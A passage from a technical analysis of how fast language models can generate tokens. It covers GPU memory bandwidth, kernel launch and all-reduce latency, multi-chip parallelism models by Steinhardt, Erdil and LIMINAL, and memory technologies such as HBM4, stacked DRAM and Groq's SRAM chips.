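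The H100 has 11.2 times the L4's bandwidth but ran the model only 3.7 times as fast. Over this range, speed therefore grew as bandwidth to the power 0.54 rather than in proportion to it. The A100 has 2.4 times the L40S's bandwidth but was only 1 percent faster. Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the model in the worked example, produced 52 tokens per second on the A100 and 62 on the H100, far below the ceilings of 127 and 209.

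Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The host CPU has to launch them one by one, about 280 for each token in Qwen-2.5-7B, and faster GPU memory doesn't shorten the launches. On the L4, each kernel runs for so long that launching adds little to the total time. The H100 finishes each kernel quickly and then sits idle until the next one is launched.

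To check this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command, without changing the kernels. Chen decided in advance to reject the explanation if replay sped up the H100 by a factor of less than about 1.15, or the L4 by more than that. Over ten fresh sessions on the H100, the average token time fell from 14.83 to 11.78 ms, a speedup of 1.26 times. On the L4, the speedup was 1.03 times.

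The experiment shows that launch overhead matters more on faster chips, but it doesn't support Chen's conclusion that this overhead is the binding constraint on the H100. Replay removed only 3.05 ms of the roughly 10 ms by which the token time exceeded the minimum. A timeline in the paper attributes about 11 ms to launches, which is hard to reconcile with so small a saving. Even with replay on both chips, the H100 was only 5.3 times as fast as the L4.

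When the text grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the minimum time for Llama 3.1 8B on the H100 rose by about half a millisecond, but the measured time rose by 10 ms. Launches can't explain this difference either, because a longer text adds few of them. It does make the attention kernels do more work, so slow attention code is a more likely cause.

### How much better software recovers

Chen used a plain PyTorch setup, and the programs that companies use to serve models do much better. In *ForgeMegakernel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang, a widely used serving program, reached 73 to 74 percent of the rated bandwidth on an H100 running Qwen3-8B at batch size 1. Compared with Chen's 81 percent on the L4, the H100 would be about 10 times as fast for 11.2 times the bandwidth. The models differ slightly, but most of the loss in Chen's experiment evidently came from the software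 rather than the chip.

Li and colleagues also explain why replay recovered so little. Replay removes the host's work, but each kernel still has to start and finish on the GPU. A GPU contains over a hundred processors that work in parallel, and none can begin the next kernel until the slowest has finished the current one. Li and colleagues fitted SGLang's timings and estimated that each kernel that reads weights takes a fixed 4.6 microseconds on top of the reading itself. Each token needs 65 to 141 such kernels, which adds 0.3 to 0.65 ms per token.

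A megakernel avoids most of this delay by combining the whole forward pass into one kernel. Each processor can then start its next task as soon as the inputs are ready, and it can fetch weights in advance. Li and colleagues had AI coding agents write megakernels for individual models, at a median cost of $177 each. For Qwen3-8B, these used 80 to 84 percent of the H100's bandwidth at text lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. *MegaOps* (Lin, Oh and Singh, 2026) kept separate kernels but let them overlap, which raised decoding throughput by 21 percent on an H100, 10 percent on an A100 and 7 percent on an L40. The gain was largest on the chip with the fastest memory, as we would expect if the delays between kernels don't shrink as bandwidth rises.

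If these delays stay constant while memory gets faster, the exponent for bandwidth equals the share of the token time that the chip spends reading. Doubling the bandwidth would then speed up decoding by only 16 percent at Chen's 27 percent utilization, and by 59 percent at SGLang's 74 percent. At 74 percent utilization on an H100, the 8-billion-parameter model from the worked example takes 6.5 ms per token, which is 1.7 ms longer than reading at the rated speed would take. If that extra 1.7 ms remained on Rubin, the model would reach about 400 tokens per second instead of 1,200. This is probably too pessimistic, because some of the 1.7 ms arises because memory never quite reaches its rated speed, and that part would shrink. But it shows that a fixed model needs new software to get the full benefit of new chips.

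### Small models and fast memory

Constant delays slow a model most when there are few bytes to read. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-written megakernel for Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights take up 2.5 GB. Memory bandwidth limits an H100 to about 1,350 tokens per second on this model. A conventional program that runs 7 kernels in each of 16 layers and loses 5 microseconds per kernel would reach only about 770 tokens per second. The megakernel used 78 percent of the bandwidth.

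On a B200, which has 2.4 times the bandwidth, the same approach took 600 to 680 microseconds per token, about half the speed of the ceiling of roughly 3,000 tokens per second. The B200 was therefore about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the H100, even with software written for low delay. Of the 600 microseconds in the faster run, the processors spent 30 waiting for weights and 250 storing and loading the intermediate results that pass from one operation to the next. These results are small, but each load or store takes about half a microsecond, and every operation has to wait for the one before it. More bandwidth would do little to shorten these delays, and memory latency has improved much more slowly than bandwidth.

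Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem, because they read few bytes for their size. On an H100, vLLM, another common serving program, ran North Mini Code at 185 tokens per second, 39 percent of its ceiling, and Cohere's megakernel reached 292, or 62 percent. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found a related error in estimates based only on bytes. Passes that used more experts took less extra time than the estimates predicted, and the gap was much larger for a model with small experts than for one with large experts. A dense model with many billions of weights has less of this problem on a single chip, but the problem returns when an operator splits the model across many chips, because each chip then reads only a small part of the weights.

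## Splitting one model across many chips

A 16-bit model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, which a B200 can read at most 57 times a second. Eight B200s that each store an eighth of the weights can read the whole model up to 457 times a second. Patel and Singh note that when a model doesn't fit on one chip, its maximum speed depends on the combined bandwidth of all the chips that share it.

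Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several chips, which all work on the same token. This speeds up even models that would fit on one chip. But the chips must combine partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes a few microseconds no matter how little data it carries. Serial speed therefore depends on these delays as well as on memory bandwidth.

### Sharing one multiplication

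Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, and four chips each store one 2,048 × 2,048 quarter of the grid. Each chip reads 8.4 MB of weights instead of 33.6 MB, which takes an A100 about 4 microseconds instead of 16.

Each chip multiplies half of the list by its block. Every number in the output is a sum over the whole list, so each chip has only part of each sum it computes. It has to add its results to those of the chip that processed the other half before the next multiplication can start. This exchange is called an all-reduce, and it leaves every participating chip with the total.

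A careful layout avoids half the all-reduces. The feed-forward stage does two multiplications in a row. If each chip stores a vertical strip of the first grid and the matching horizontal strip of the second, its results from the first multiplication are the inputs it needs for the second, so the chips exchange nothing in between. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as one all-reduce after the attention stage and one after the feed-forward stage. With many chips, the strips become inefficiently thin and square blocks work better, but then each of the four multiplications in a layer needs its own all-reduce. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token needs 160 all-reduces with strips and 320 with blocks.

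### Steinhardt's tiling argument

In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked out how fast a model could run if the exchanges between chips took no time. Erdil later set out to explain why real services are much slower than Steinhardt's estimate.

Let C be a chip's arithmetic speed and M its memory bandwidth (B in the single-chip formulas above). Each chip stores a block of m × m weights at 16 bits and processes a batch of b requests. For one multiplication it has to

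- read 2m² bytes of weights,
- read and write 4mb bytes of inputs and outputs, and
- do 2m²b arithmetic operations.

The slower of memory and arithmetic determines the time:

time = max((2m² + 4mb)/M, 2m²b/C)

With smaller blocks and batches, each chip has less to do and the multiplication finishes sooner. But the arithmetic shrinks faster than the memory traffic, so below a certain size the arithmetic units have to wait for memory. The smallest size that keeps them fully busy is m = b = 3C/M, where the two terms are equal. Substituting gives

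time = 54C²/M³.

For an A100, the blocks are about 456 weights wide and the multiplication takes 0.6 µs. Neither figure depends on the model's width, because a wider matrix is split across more chips.

An operator can go faster still by letting the arithmetic units idle some of the time. If m and b both shrink by a factor of k, each chip's arithmetic falls by k³ but its memory traffic falls by only k². Memory is then the bottleneck, so the multiplication takes 1/k² as long, and the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of that time.

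With k = 2, each matrix occupies four times as many chips and each group of chips serves half as many requests, so serving the same number of requests takes eight times as many chips. The chips finish in a quarter of the time, so each token uses twice as much chip time. Erdil points out that without delays between chips, an operator could keep quadrupling the speed for each doubling of the cost per token.

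The formula assumes a very fast network, with about 3.8 TB/s into each machine of eight A100s. Steinhardt thought a high-end network could reach 2 TB/s, which would raise the time to 1.2 µs. At 400 GB/s, a figure he also uses for A100s, his formula for slower networks gives about 21 µs.

He knew that delays would eventually stop the k² trade from working, so he allowed about 1.5 µs for them in each multiplication. He also assumed that chips reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak, and arrived at a total of 4 to 5 µs per multiplication. By his count, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from DeepMind, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a forward pass would take about 0.7 ms, or roughly 1,400 tokens per second.

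### Comparing chips by M³/C²

The time is proportional to C²/M³, so its inverse, M³/C², measures how fast a chip can run a split model at full utilization. Steinhardt calculated this for NVIDIA's GPUs and found that it tended to fall, from 53 million for the P100 to 7.2 million for the H100. If that trend were real, it would be harder with each generation to decode quickly without wasting arithmetic capacity.

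Most of the fall comes from inconsistent inputs. The H100 figure uses 2,000 trillion operations per second, the chip's 8-bit speed, while the A100 figure uses 16-bit speed. The P100 figure uses 84 trillion, four times that chip's 16-bit speed. The table shows the measure recalculated from the 16-bit speeds and memory bandwidths given earlier, and adds current chips.

| Chip | Year | Steinhardt's M³/C² (millions) | M³/C² at 16 bits (millions) | Time per multiplication, 54C²/M³ (µs) |
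|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 53 | 880 | 0.06 |
| V100 | 2017 | 47 | 51 | 1.07 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 87 | 88 | 0.61 |
| H100 | 2022 | 7.2 | 38 | 1.41 |
| H200 | 2024 | – | 113 | 0.48 |
| B200 | 2024 | – | 106 | 0.51 |
| B300 | 2025 | – | 82 | 0.66 |
| Rubin | 2026 | – | 440 | 0.12 |

The P100 scores highest because it has no tensor cores, so its arithmetic is slow enough that memory can easily supply the data it needs. Scores show no downward trend among later chips. The H100 scores lowest, every chip after it scores at least twice as high, and Rubin scores more than eleven times as high. The measure cubes memory bandwidth, so one generation of much faster memory can raise the score a lot.

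Using 8-bit numbers wouldn't have made the H100 worse either. It would do an 8-bit multiplication in half the time of a 16-bit one. Shorter numbers also reduce memory traffic, which lowers the constant in the formula from 54 to 6.75.

Faster arithmetic lowers the score because a chip with faster arithmetic needs larger blocks to stay busy. The operator can still keep the old block size, in which case the model runs at least as fast as before and the extra arithmetic capacity sits idle. M³/C² is therefore a guide to how fast the model can run cheaply, with its chips kept busy, rather than to its top speed.

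For top speed, the last column matters more. On most of these chips a multiplication would take around a microsecond or less, and the all-reduce after it takes longer. *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) measured 2.54 µs for a small all-reduce on H100s. Adding this to the 1.41 µs in the table gives 3.95 µs. Halving utilization cuts the multiplication to 0.35 µs and the total to 2.89 µs, so the model runs 1.4 times as fast instead of 4 times. Lowering utilization further can't raise the gain above about 1.6 times.

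### Inside an all-reduce

When a system serves one request, its chips exchange very short messages. Taneja and colleagues put them at 4 to 8 KB for most leading models. An H100 can receive 450 GB/s over its links, so 8 KB takes about 0.02 µs to transfer. But the standard method took 5.11 µs on eight H200s, so nearly all of that time is delay rather than data transfer.

Part of the delay comes from coordination. A chip can't add up the other chips' results until they arrive, and it can't reuse the memory holding its own results until the others have read them. Programs usually enforce these waits with barriers, at which every chip signals all the others and waits for their signals. Barriers accounted for 3.15 of the 5.11 µs.

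More link bandwidth does little to help with this. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) measured traffic between A100s during decoding and found that it leveled off at about 150 GB/s, a quarter of what the links can carry. Bandwidth matters more for large batches, which need larger messages. On eight B300s, Wang and colleagues' own method took 3.33 µs for 1 KB, 7.08 µs for 1 MB and 42 µs for 16 MB.

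The delay also depends on the route the messages take. In a ring, each chip passes a partial sum to the next until the sums are complete, and then the totals go around in the same way. With R chips, this takes 2(R − 1) sequential hops. In a tree, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of R. In a one-shot all-reduce, every chip sends its results directly to all the others at once, which takes one step but moves more data.

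### Erdil's minimum token time

Erdil's answer to the tiling argument is to add the hops to the memory-read time. He arranges n chips in a square grid, so that each all-reduce involves one row or column of √n chips, and he assumes that they form a ring. With L layers, r all-reduces per layer, a hop latency of h and W bytes of weights,

token time = 2Lrh(√n − 1) + W/(nM).

The first term is the time spent on messages, which grows with the number of chips. The second is the time spent reading weights, which shrinks. Arithmetic doesn't appear as long as the batch stays below its critical size. To find the best number of chips, set the derivative with respect to n to zero:

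Lrh/√n = W/(n²M)

n = (W/(LrhM))^(2/3)

Putting this back into the first formula gives the shortest possible token time:

minimum token time = 3 · (Lrh)^(2/3) · (W/M)^(1/3) − 2Lrh

For large models the last term is fairly small, so Erdil drops it to get a simple approximation. If the formula for n gives less than one, a single chip is fastest.

For Llama 3 70B on H100s, with four all-reduces per layer and 1 µs per hop, one hop for every all-reduce in the forward pass adds up to Lrh = 80 × 4 × 1 µs = 0.32 ms. A single H100 with enough memory would need W/M = 42 ms to read the weights. The ratio of these times is about 131, and raising it to the power 2/3 gives the optimum of 26 chips. Each token then takes about 2.6 ms for messages and 1.6 ms for reading weights, so the model produces 234 tokens per second, compared with 24 on the hypothetical single chip. With four times as many chips, 104,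 the speed would fall to about 160 tokens per second, because the longer rings would add more time than the extra bandwidth saved.

Erdil gives these maximum speeds for five models on H100s:

| Model | Best number of chips | Maximum serial speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 173 | 56 |

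Erdil's estimate of 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B is a sixth of Steinhardt's estimate for Chinchilla, which has the same number of weights, even though the H100 is a newer chip. Erdil counts twice as many sequential multiplications as Steinhardt and assumes that the delay grows with the number of chips.

Erdil lists several reasons why real speeds should be lower than those in the table. An operator may prefer a cheaper, slower setup, and Erdil calculates full price-speed curves for this trade-off. Long texts add cache reads. The number of chips has to be a whole number that divides the matrices evenly, and some all-reduces involve more than √n chips. The formula also includes only the hops and omits the fixed time needed to start an all-reduce, which matters most for small models.

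Other simplifications make the model's speed estimates too low. It assumes that chips read nothing while they wait for messages, but an H100 has about 50 MB of cache, so 35 of them could together load a whole layer of a 70-billion-weight model in advance. The PaLM figure uses four all-reduces per layer, although PaLM runs its attention and feed-forward stages side by side and may need only two. That design would make PaLM about 1.5 times as fast, but developers cannot apply it to a finished model.

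### How the minimum responds to better hardware

At the best number of chips, a large model spends about two thirds of its time sending messages between chips and one third reading weights. These shares are the exponents mentioned earlier, so doubling memory bandwidth raises the maximum speed by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and halving hop latency raises it by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Faster arithmetic doesn't change the maximum speed, but it lets more requests share the same chips.

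The approximation slightly favors latency. For Llama 3 70B, the exact formula gives a speedup of 1.31 times for doubled bandwidth and 1.54 times for halved latency. The best number of chips falls from 26 to 16 with twice the bandwidth and rises to 41 with half the latency.

With these exponents, the minimum token time falls slowly. If memory bandwidth doubles every four years, as in Epoch AI's older estimate, and hop latency does not improve, the minimum token time takes about twelve years to halve. If bandwidth grows 30 percent a year, which fits NVIDIA's chips better, halving takes about eight years. At that growth rate, it would take about four years if latency also improved as fast as Patterson's rule allows, by the square root of the gain in bandwidth. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on latency as on memory bandwidth.

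### The square-root rule for model size

The same formula gives a rule for how model size affects speed. The number of weights is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so the minimum token time is proportional to

layers × width^(2/3).

Doubling a model's number of layers doubles the time per token, but doubling its width raises that time by only 59 percent, even though each layer then has four times as many weights. Chips can share the work within a layer but have to process the layers in order, so a shallow, wide model is faster than a deep, narrow one with the same number of weights.

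Developers usually increase depth and width together. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of weights N, which Erdil finds roughly true of one well-known family of models, the token time is proportional to

(N^(1/4))^(2/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(1/2).

A dense model with four times as many weights is then half as fast.

Erdil compares this square-root rule with measurements by Pope and colleagues at Google, who ran three sizes of PaLM on clusters of TPUs and tried to minimize the time per token. Their best times were 4 ms for 8 billion weights, 13 ms for 62 billion and 32 ms for 540 billion. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 ms for the two larger ones. The fit is good, although three points are too few to rule out a slightly different exponent. For Llama models on NVIDIA chips, given 400 tokens per second at 8 billion weights, the rule predicts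 135 at 70 billion and 56 at 405 billion. Erdil found these predictions consistent with the speeds of the leading services in 2024.

He warns against reading too much into the agreement, since the model leaves out several effects that would slow large models further, and these seem to cancel against others. The speeds in his own table also fall faster with model size than the rule predicts. Llama 3 70B is 4.1 times as slow as Llama 3 8B, while the square root of the size ratio is 3. The dropped term, −2Lrh, explains much of the difference, because it shortens the token time proportionally more for small models.

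### Is the delay falling?

Wang and colleagues timed the same 1 KB all-reduce on three NVIDIA chips. It took 2.54 µs on the H100, 2.46 µs on the H200 and 3.33 µs on the B300, even though the B300 has twice the link bandwidth of the other two. Three chips and one communication library are weak evidence for a trend, but the timings fit the assumption that latency stays constant better than they fit Patterson's rule.

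Software has brought larger gains. Erdil's more detailed model uses figures from NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library. In this model, each all-reduce takes 6.8 µs before the first extra hop, plus 10 µs for each doubling of the number of servers involved, and launching each multiplication takes another 4 µs. For the 320 multiplications in Llama 3 70B, the 6.8 and 4 µs alone add up to about 3.5 ms per token, not counting the time spent reading weights. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) rewrote part of NCCL without barriers. On four GB200s, which use the same generation of chip as the B200, the time for a small all-reduce fell from 11.0 µs with NCCL's ring method to 2.37 µs. When they ran several models with long texts on four or eight chips, the best version cut the time per token by 7 to 13 percent.

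Shen and colleagues also calculated how much further software could reduce latency. In the fastest possible all-reduce, a chip loads data from its own cache (0.306 µs), writes it to the other chips' caches (0.792 µs), and each of them loads it from there (0.306 µs). These steps take 1.404 µs in total on a GB200. Their best program came within 7 percent of this limit on two chips. On four chips, where latency is 2.37 µs, better software could reduce it by at most another factor of 1.7. This kind of improvement also works on older hardware (2.54 µs on H100s), so it shouldn't count as a hardware trend. Once software reaches the limit, latency can fall only if the chips and links themselves respond faster.

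### One-shot exchanges in larger groups

Erdil's result that extra chips eventually slow a model down depends on using a ring all-reduce. A one-shot all-reduce takes the same number of steps however many chips take part. Shen and colleagues' limit doesn't depend on the number of chips either. On 64 chips, the best one-shot programs were about 70 percent above it, or 2.4 µs.

If each all-reduce takes a fixed time t, the formula becomes

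token time = Lrt + W/(nM).

Adding chips now always shortens the token time, but by less and less, and the time can't fall below Lrt. With two all-reduces per layer, Llama 3 70B needs 160 per token, which take 0.38 ms at 2.4 µs each. Reading the weights takes another 0.27 ms on 64 chips with the bandwidth of a B200. The total of 0.65 ms would allow about 1,500 tokens per second, compared with about 330 from Erdil's formula for the same chip.

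No real system will reach this figure, because the 2.4 µs is for a 128-byte message, while this model's messages are 16 KB, and because the calculation leaves out everything the chips do besides reading weights and exchanging results. The calculation still suggests that Erdil's maximum speeds are limits for ring exchanges rather than for GPUs in general. On 64 chips, messages take 58 percent of the time and reading weights takes 42 percent, so the exponent for bandwidth is somewhat higher than in Erdil's model. As the operator adds chips, the exponent for latency approaches one and the exponent for bandwidth approaches zero.

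One-shot exchanges need direct, fast links between all the chips. An H100 server links 8, so Erdil's 26 chips would span four servers. Delays between servers are much longer, which is why the feed-forward stage that Shrestha and colleagues timed ran slower on 64 GPUs than on 8, even though each GPU had an eighth as much arithmetic to do. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) found that NCCL was fast within a server but scaled poorly across servers. For messages of 512 KB to 1 MB, NCCL took 1.5 to 2 times as long as a library from conventional supercomputing.

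NVIDIA's newer racks link 72 GPUs directly, and the company plans to link up to 1,152. Linking more GPUs is a hardware gain for serial speed that doesn't show up in measurements of single hops. It has diminishing returns because it doesn't shorten each exchange between chips.

Larger groups of chips may also spend more time waiting for their slowest member. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) profiled about 300,000 exchanges during the training of four language models. GPUs with identical work reached the same exchange hundreds or thousands of microseconds apart, mainly because their matrix multiplications took different amounts of time. In a group of eight, waiting took up nearly 40 percent of the communication time in tensor parallelism, and the paper's statistical model predicts that waiting time grows at least logarithmically with group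 size.

Decoding is probably affected less, because its multiplications are far shorter and give the GPUs less time to fall out of step. Taneja and colleagues found that GPUs stayed almost perfectly in step after the first all-reduce of each token. But they tested at most eight GPUs, so the problem could still appear in groups of 72 or more.

### What eight chips gain in practice

Taneja and colleagues also measured how much splitting speeds up a small model. They ran Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights for a single request, using a megakernel to keep other delays low. One H200 took 2.73 ms per token, or 366 tokens per second. Eight H200s took 1.43 ms, or 699 tokens per second, so eight times the bandwidth made the model 1.9 times as fast.

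They then removed the all-reduces, which ruins the output but shows how much time they take. The token time fell to about 1.0 ms. Perfect sharing would have cut it to 0.34 ms, so the all-reduces account for only about 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest comes from the delays inside each chip described earlier, which don't shrink when the chip has fewer weights to read. Erdil's formula gives 0.68 ms for this setup, less than half the measured time, which supports his warning about small models.

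The same eight chips ran the model 18.6 percent faster when an all-reduce took 2.44 µs instead of 5.11 µs. Qwen3.5-397B, a large mixture-of-experts model, ran 13.1 percent faster. All-reduces take a smaller share of the time when a system serves many requests. In a workload that Wang and colleagues profiled, all-reduces took 1.68 ms of a 14.73 ms step, or 11 percent.

Ma and Patterson argue that designers should now accept lower link bandwidth in return for shorter delays, because networks for AI chips date from when training was the main use. They suggest layouts with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results on the way, and chips that put small incoming messages directly into on-chip memory. More memory per chip would also help, because a model split across fewer chips needs fewer hops.

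## Faster memory, on-chip memory and weights built into silicon

When several chips run a model together, they spend part of each token's time reading weights and much of the rest exchanging results. Memory bandwidth per chip usually grows about 30 percent a year, but some designs raise it by a large factor in one step by putting faster memory next to the processor, keeping the whole model in memory on the processor itself, or building one model's weights into the chip's circuits. Serial speed then rises by much less than bandwidth, because the chips still have to exchange results.

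### A limit study of five kinds of memory

To find the highest speeds that hardware could allow, Davies and colleagues built a performance model called LIMINAL. Its core is a short formula:

token time = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + exchange time

The first two terms divide the work by the combined arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of all the chips. The exchange time is

time per all-reduce × all-reduces per layer × number of layers,

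plus 0.1 µs whenever one group of chips hands a token on to the group that stores the next layers. Davies and colleagues assume 8-bit weights and three all-reduces per layer. An all-reduce takes 0.2 µs on fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 µs on larger groups, which can have up to 128 chips.

The table compares five imaginary chips. DRAM is the ordinary main memory of computers, and HBM is one way of packaging it. HBM3e is the version of HBM in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. SRAM is the much faster but bulkier memory that processors use for their caches. The last chip is a wafer of 25 linked dies, and each of the others is a single large die.

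| Memory | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Capacity per chip (GB) | Chips needed to store Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 4 | 96 | 5 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 | 3 |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | 30 | 36 | 12 |
| SRAM | 117 | 0.5 | about 790 |
| SRAM on a wafer | 2,250 | 11 | 37 |

With HBM3e, 128 chips read the weights of Llama 3 405B in about 0.72 ms. The model has 126 layers, so each token needs 378 all-reduces, which take another 0.57 ms. The total of 1.29 ms gives the 776 tokens per second mentioned earlier. With a text of 128K tokens, the speed falls to 743 tokens per second.

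Faster memory shortens only the 0.72 ms. The formula gives about 1,380 tokens per second for 128 chips with HBM4 and about 1,510 with stacked DRAM, so 7.5 times the bandwidth roughly doubles the speed. For long texts, Davies and colleagues put stacked DRAM, SRAM and the wafer between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second. The wafer also benefits from shorter all-reduces, which take 0.8 µs.

They also report that four times the bandwidth makes Llama 3 405B about three times as fast, but this depends on very fast all-reduces. The formula gives a threefold gain if an all-reduce takes 0.2 µs, the value they used when varying bandwidth alone, but only a 1.7-fold gain if it takes 1.5 µs.

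Davies and colleagues conclude that faster memory is largely wasted unless all-reduces take around 1 µs. Replacing HBM3e with stacked DRAM makes the 405B model 2.3 times as fast when all-reduces take 1 µs, but only 1.3 times as fast when they take 5 µs. With HBM3e, they found that 128 chips outperformed 8 chips even when all-reduces took 10 µs on the 128 chips, the longest time tested, and 0.2 µs on the 8.

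The formula also shows why 10,000 tokens per second is hard for a large model. At that speed, each token takes 100 µs. Even if Llama 3 405B spent all of that time on its 378 all-reduces and none on reading weights, each all-reduce would have to finish in 0.26 µs. Davies and colleagues therefore think such speeds require smaller models, shorter texts or methods that produce several tokens at once. The first two don't help a fixed model working on a given text.

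### Later versions of LIMINAL

Later versions changed the figures for mixture-of-experts models. The original study gave DeepSeek-V3 661 tokens per second on 128 HBM3e chips. *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides by the study's co-author Sankaralingam, gives 2,400. The formula yields the old figure if the chips read all of the model's experts for every token. The new figure is close to the result for reading only the experts in use, which is more realistic for a single request. The slides also give 2,600 tokens per second for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, and 5,000 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The figures for the dense Llama models barely changed.

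The evidence for the formula's accuracy has also improved. In the original study, it predicted 146 µs for one large multiplication on an H100, but the measured time was 736 µs. Davies and colleagues blamed software for much of the gap. LIMINAL's predicted speeds were also 1.6 to 2.3 times too high when compared with a detailed simulation of a commercial chip. The current version, *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), reports a mean error of 7.6 percent against language models running on existing hardware. This close fit supports the formula, but it can't confirm the assumption that exchanges across 128 chips take 1.5 µs. The paper still concludes that significant gains beyond 10,000 tokens per second will need new algorithms as well as new hardware.

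### Why LIMINAL and Erdil disagree

For Llama 3 70B, LIMINAL gives 2,059 tokens per second, almost nine times the maximum of 234 that Erdil calculated. The table starts from his assumptions and replaces them with LIMINAL's, one at a time. The first four rows use the number of chips that is best according to his formula.

| Change in assumptions | Chips | Serial speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Erdil's result for H100s) | 26 | 234 |
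| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights | 16 | 310 |
| 4 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 3.35 | 14 | 330 |
| Three all-reduces per layer instead of four | 17 | 400 |
| 1.5 µs per all-reduce, however many chips take part | 17 | 730 |
| More chips | 128 | 2,000 |

The last two changes account for a factor of five. They should be counted together because, with Erdil's ring exchanges, 128 chips would run at about 200 tokens per second, which is slower than 17 chips.

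LIMINAL's 1.5 µs comes from measurements on other kinds of hardware, including chips that use CXL, a standard for linking processors and memory. The best programs described earlier took about 2.4 µs for a tiny message on 64 NVIDIA chips. At 2.4 µs, LIMINAL's estimate for Llama 3 70B would be about 1,400 tokens per second. LIMINAL also leaves out software overhead and most of the delays inside each chip, which took up much of the time in the measurements on small models. A real system of 128 GPUs would probably run at well under 2,000 tokens per second, but could be several times as fast as Erdil's maximum.

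As in Erdil's model, exchanges are the main bottleneck. They account for about three quarters of the time per token in LIMINAL's result for the 70B model.

### HBM4 and memory stacked on the processor

NVIDIA's Rubin already uses HBM4, although it needs two dies to reach the bandwidth that the limit study assumes for one. LIMINAL's formula gives about 790 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B on a rack of 72 B200s and about 1,160 on a rack of 72 Rubins. Rubin has 2.4 times the B200's bandwidth, so the model runs about 1.5 times as fast if the exchanges between chips take as long as before.

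Ma and Patterson list the bandwidth of a single HBM stack as 128 GB/s in 2013 and 2,048 GB/s in 2026, growth of 24 percent a year. Total bandwidth per GPU grew faster, partly because manufacturers fitted more stacks, from four on the V100 to eight on Rubin. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of a given HBM capacity or bandwidth rose 35 percent, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

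HBM sits beside the processor, so all its data has to cross the processor's edge. Stacking DRAM on top of the processor instead allows vertical connections across the whole area. Ma and Patterson distinguish two versions. One moves the processor into the bottom layer of an ordinary HBM stack, which cuts power use to a half or a third but leaves bandwidth unchanged. The other uses a custom stack with more connections, which can also raise bandwidth.

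A stack is harder to cool than a flat chip. Ma and Patterson suggest running its arithmetic units at a lower clock speed and voltage, since decoding needs little arithmetic. This would barely reduce the serial speed of a single request. Capacity is a bigger problem, at least in the limit study, where the stacked chip stores less than a fifth as much as the HBM4 chip.

A more radical option is to put small processors inside the memory dies, which Ma and Patterson estimate could give 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But software would have to split the model into 32 to 64 MB pieces that rarely depend on each other's results. Davies and colleagues modelled CENT, a published design of this kind, and estimated that it would run Llama 3 70B at 289 tokens per second with 4,096 tokens of text, compared with 486 on eight HBM3e chips. With 128K tokens of text, CENT's estimated speed fell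 to 38 tokens per second because the design processes attention on a single device.

Ma and Patterson also propose high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used in solid-state drives. One stack would store 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and read at the same 1.6 TB/s. Flash wears out when rewritten often, so it suits weights better than the KV cache. It would first make giant models cheaper to store. Reading a full stack would take about 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for HBM4, so an operator who used the extra capacity to run a model on fewer stacks would read its weights more slowly. Serial speed would rise only if shorter exchanges in the smaller system saved more time than the slower reads added.

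Ma and Patterson suggest using links with shorter delays. They also suggest that when a message is late, a chip could continue with made-up data or an earlier result. This would reduce the time spent waiting for slow chips, but it would change the model's outputs, so it wouldn't count as running a fixed model faster.

### Groq's SRAM chips

Storing the weights in SRAM removes almost all of the time spent reading them. The table compares two GPUs with the two best-known SRAM designs. If a model fills the memory of any number of identical chips and they all read at once, reading the whole model takes as long as one chip takes to read its own memory.

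| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read its whole memory | Chips needed for 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 24 ms | 1 |
| Rubin | 288 | 19.2 | 15 ms | 1 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 | 156 | 3 µs | 140 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 21,000 | 2 µs | 2 |

Groq designed chips that use SRAM instead of HBM. In December 2025 NVIDIA licensed the technology and hired most of Groq's engineers in a deal worth $20 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a rack of the resulting Groq 3 LPX system contains 256 chips with a total of 128 GB of memory. Together the chips read memory at 40,000 TB/s, and a message takes 350 ns to travel between chips.

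Groq's chips also save time on coordination. The compiler, the software that prepares a model for the chips, schedules in advance what every chip does in each clock cycle. The chips follow one virtual clock and forward messages themselves, along routes the compiler has already set. This should avoid much of the waiting that barriers cause on GPUs.

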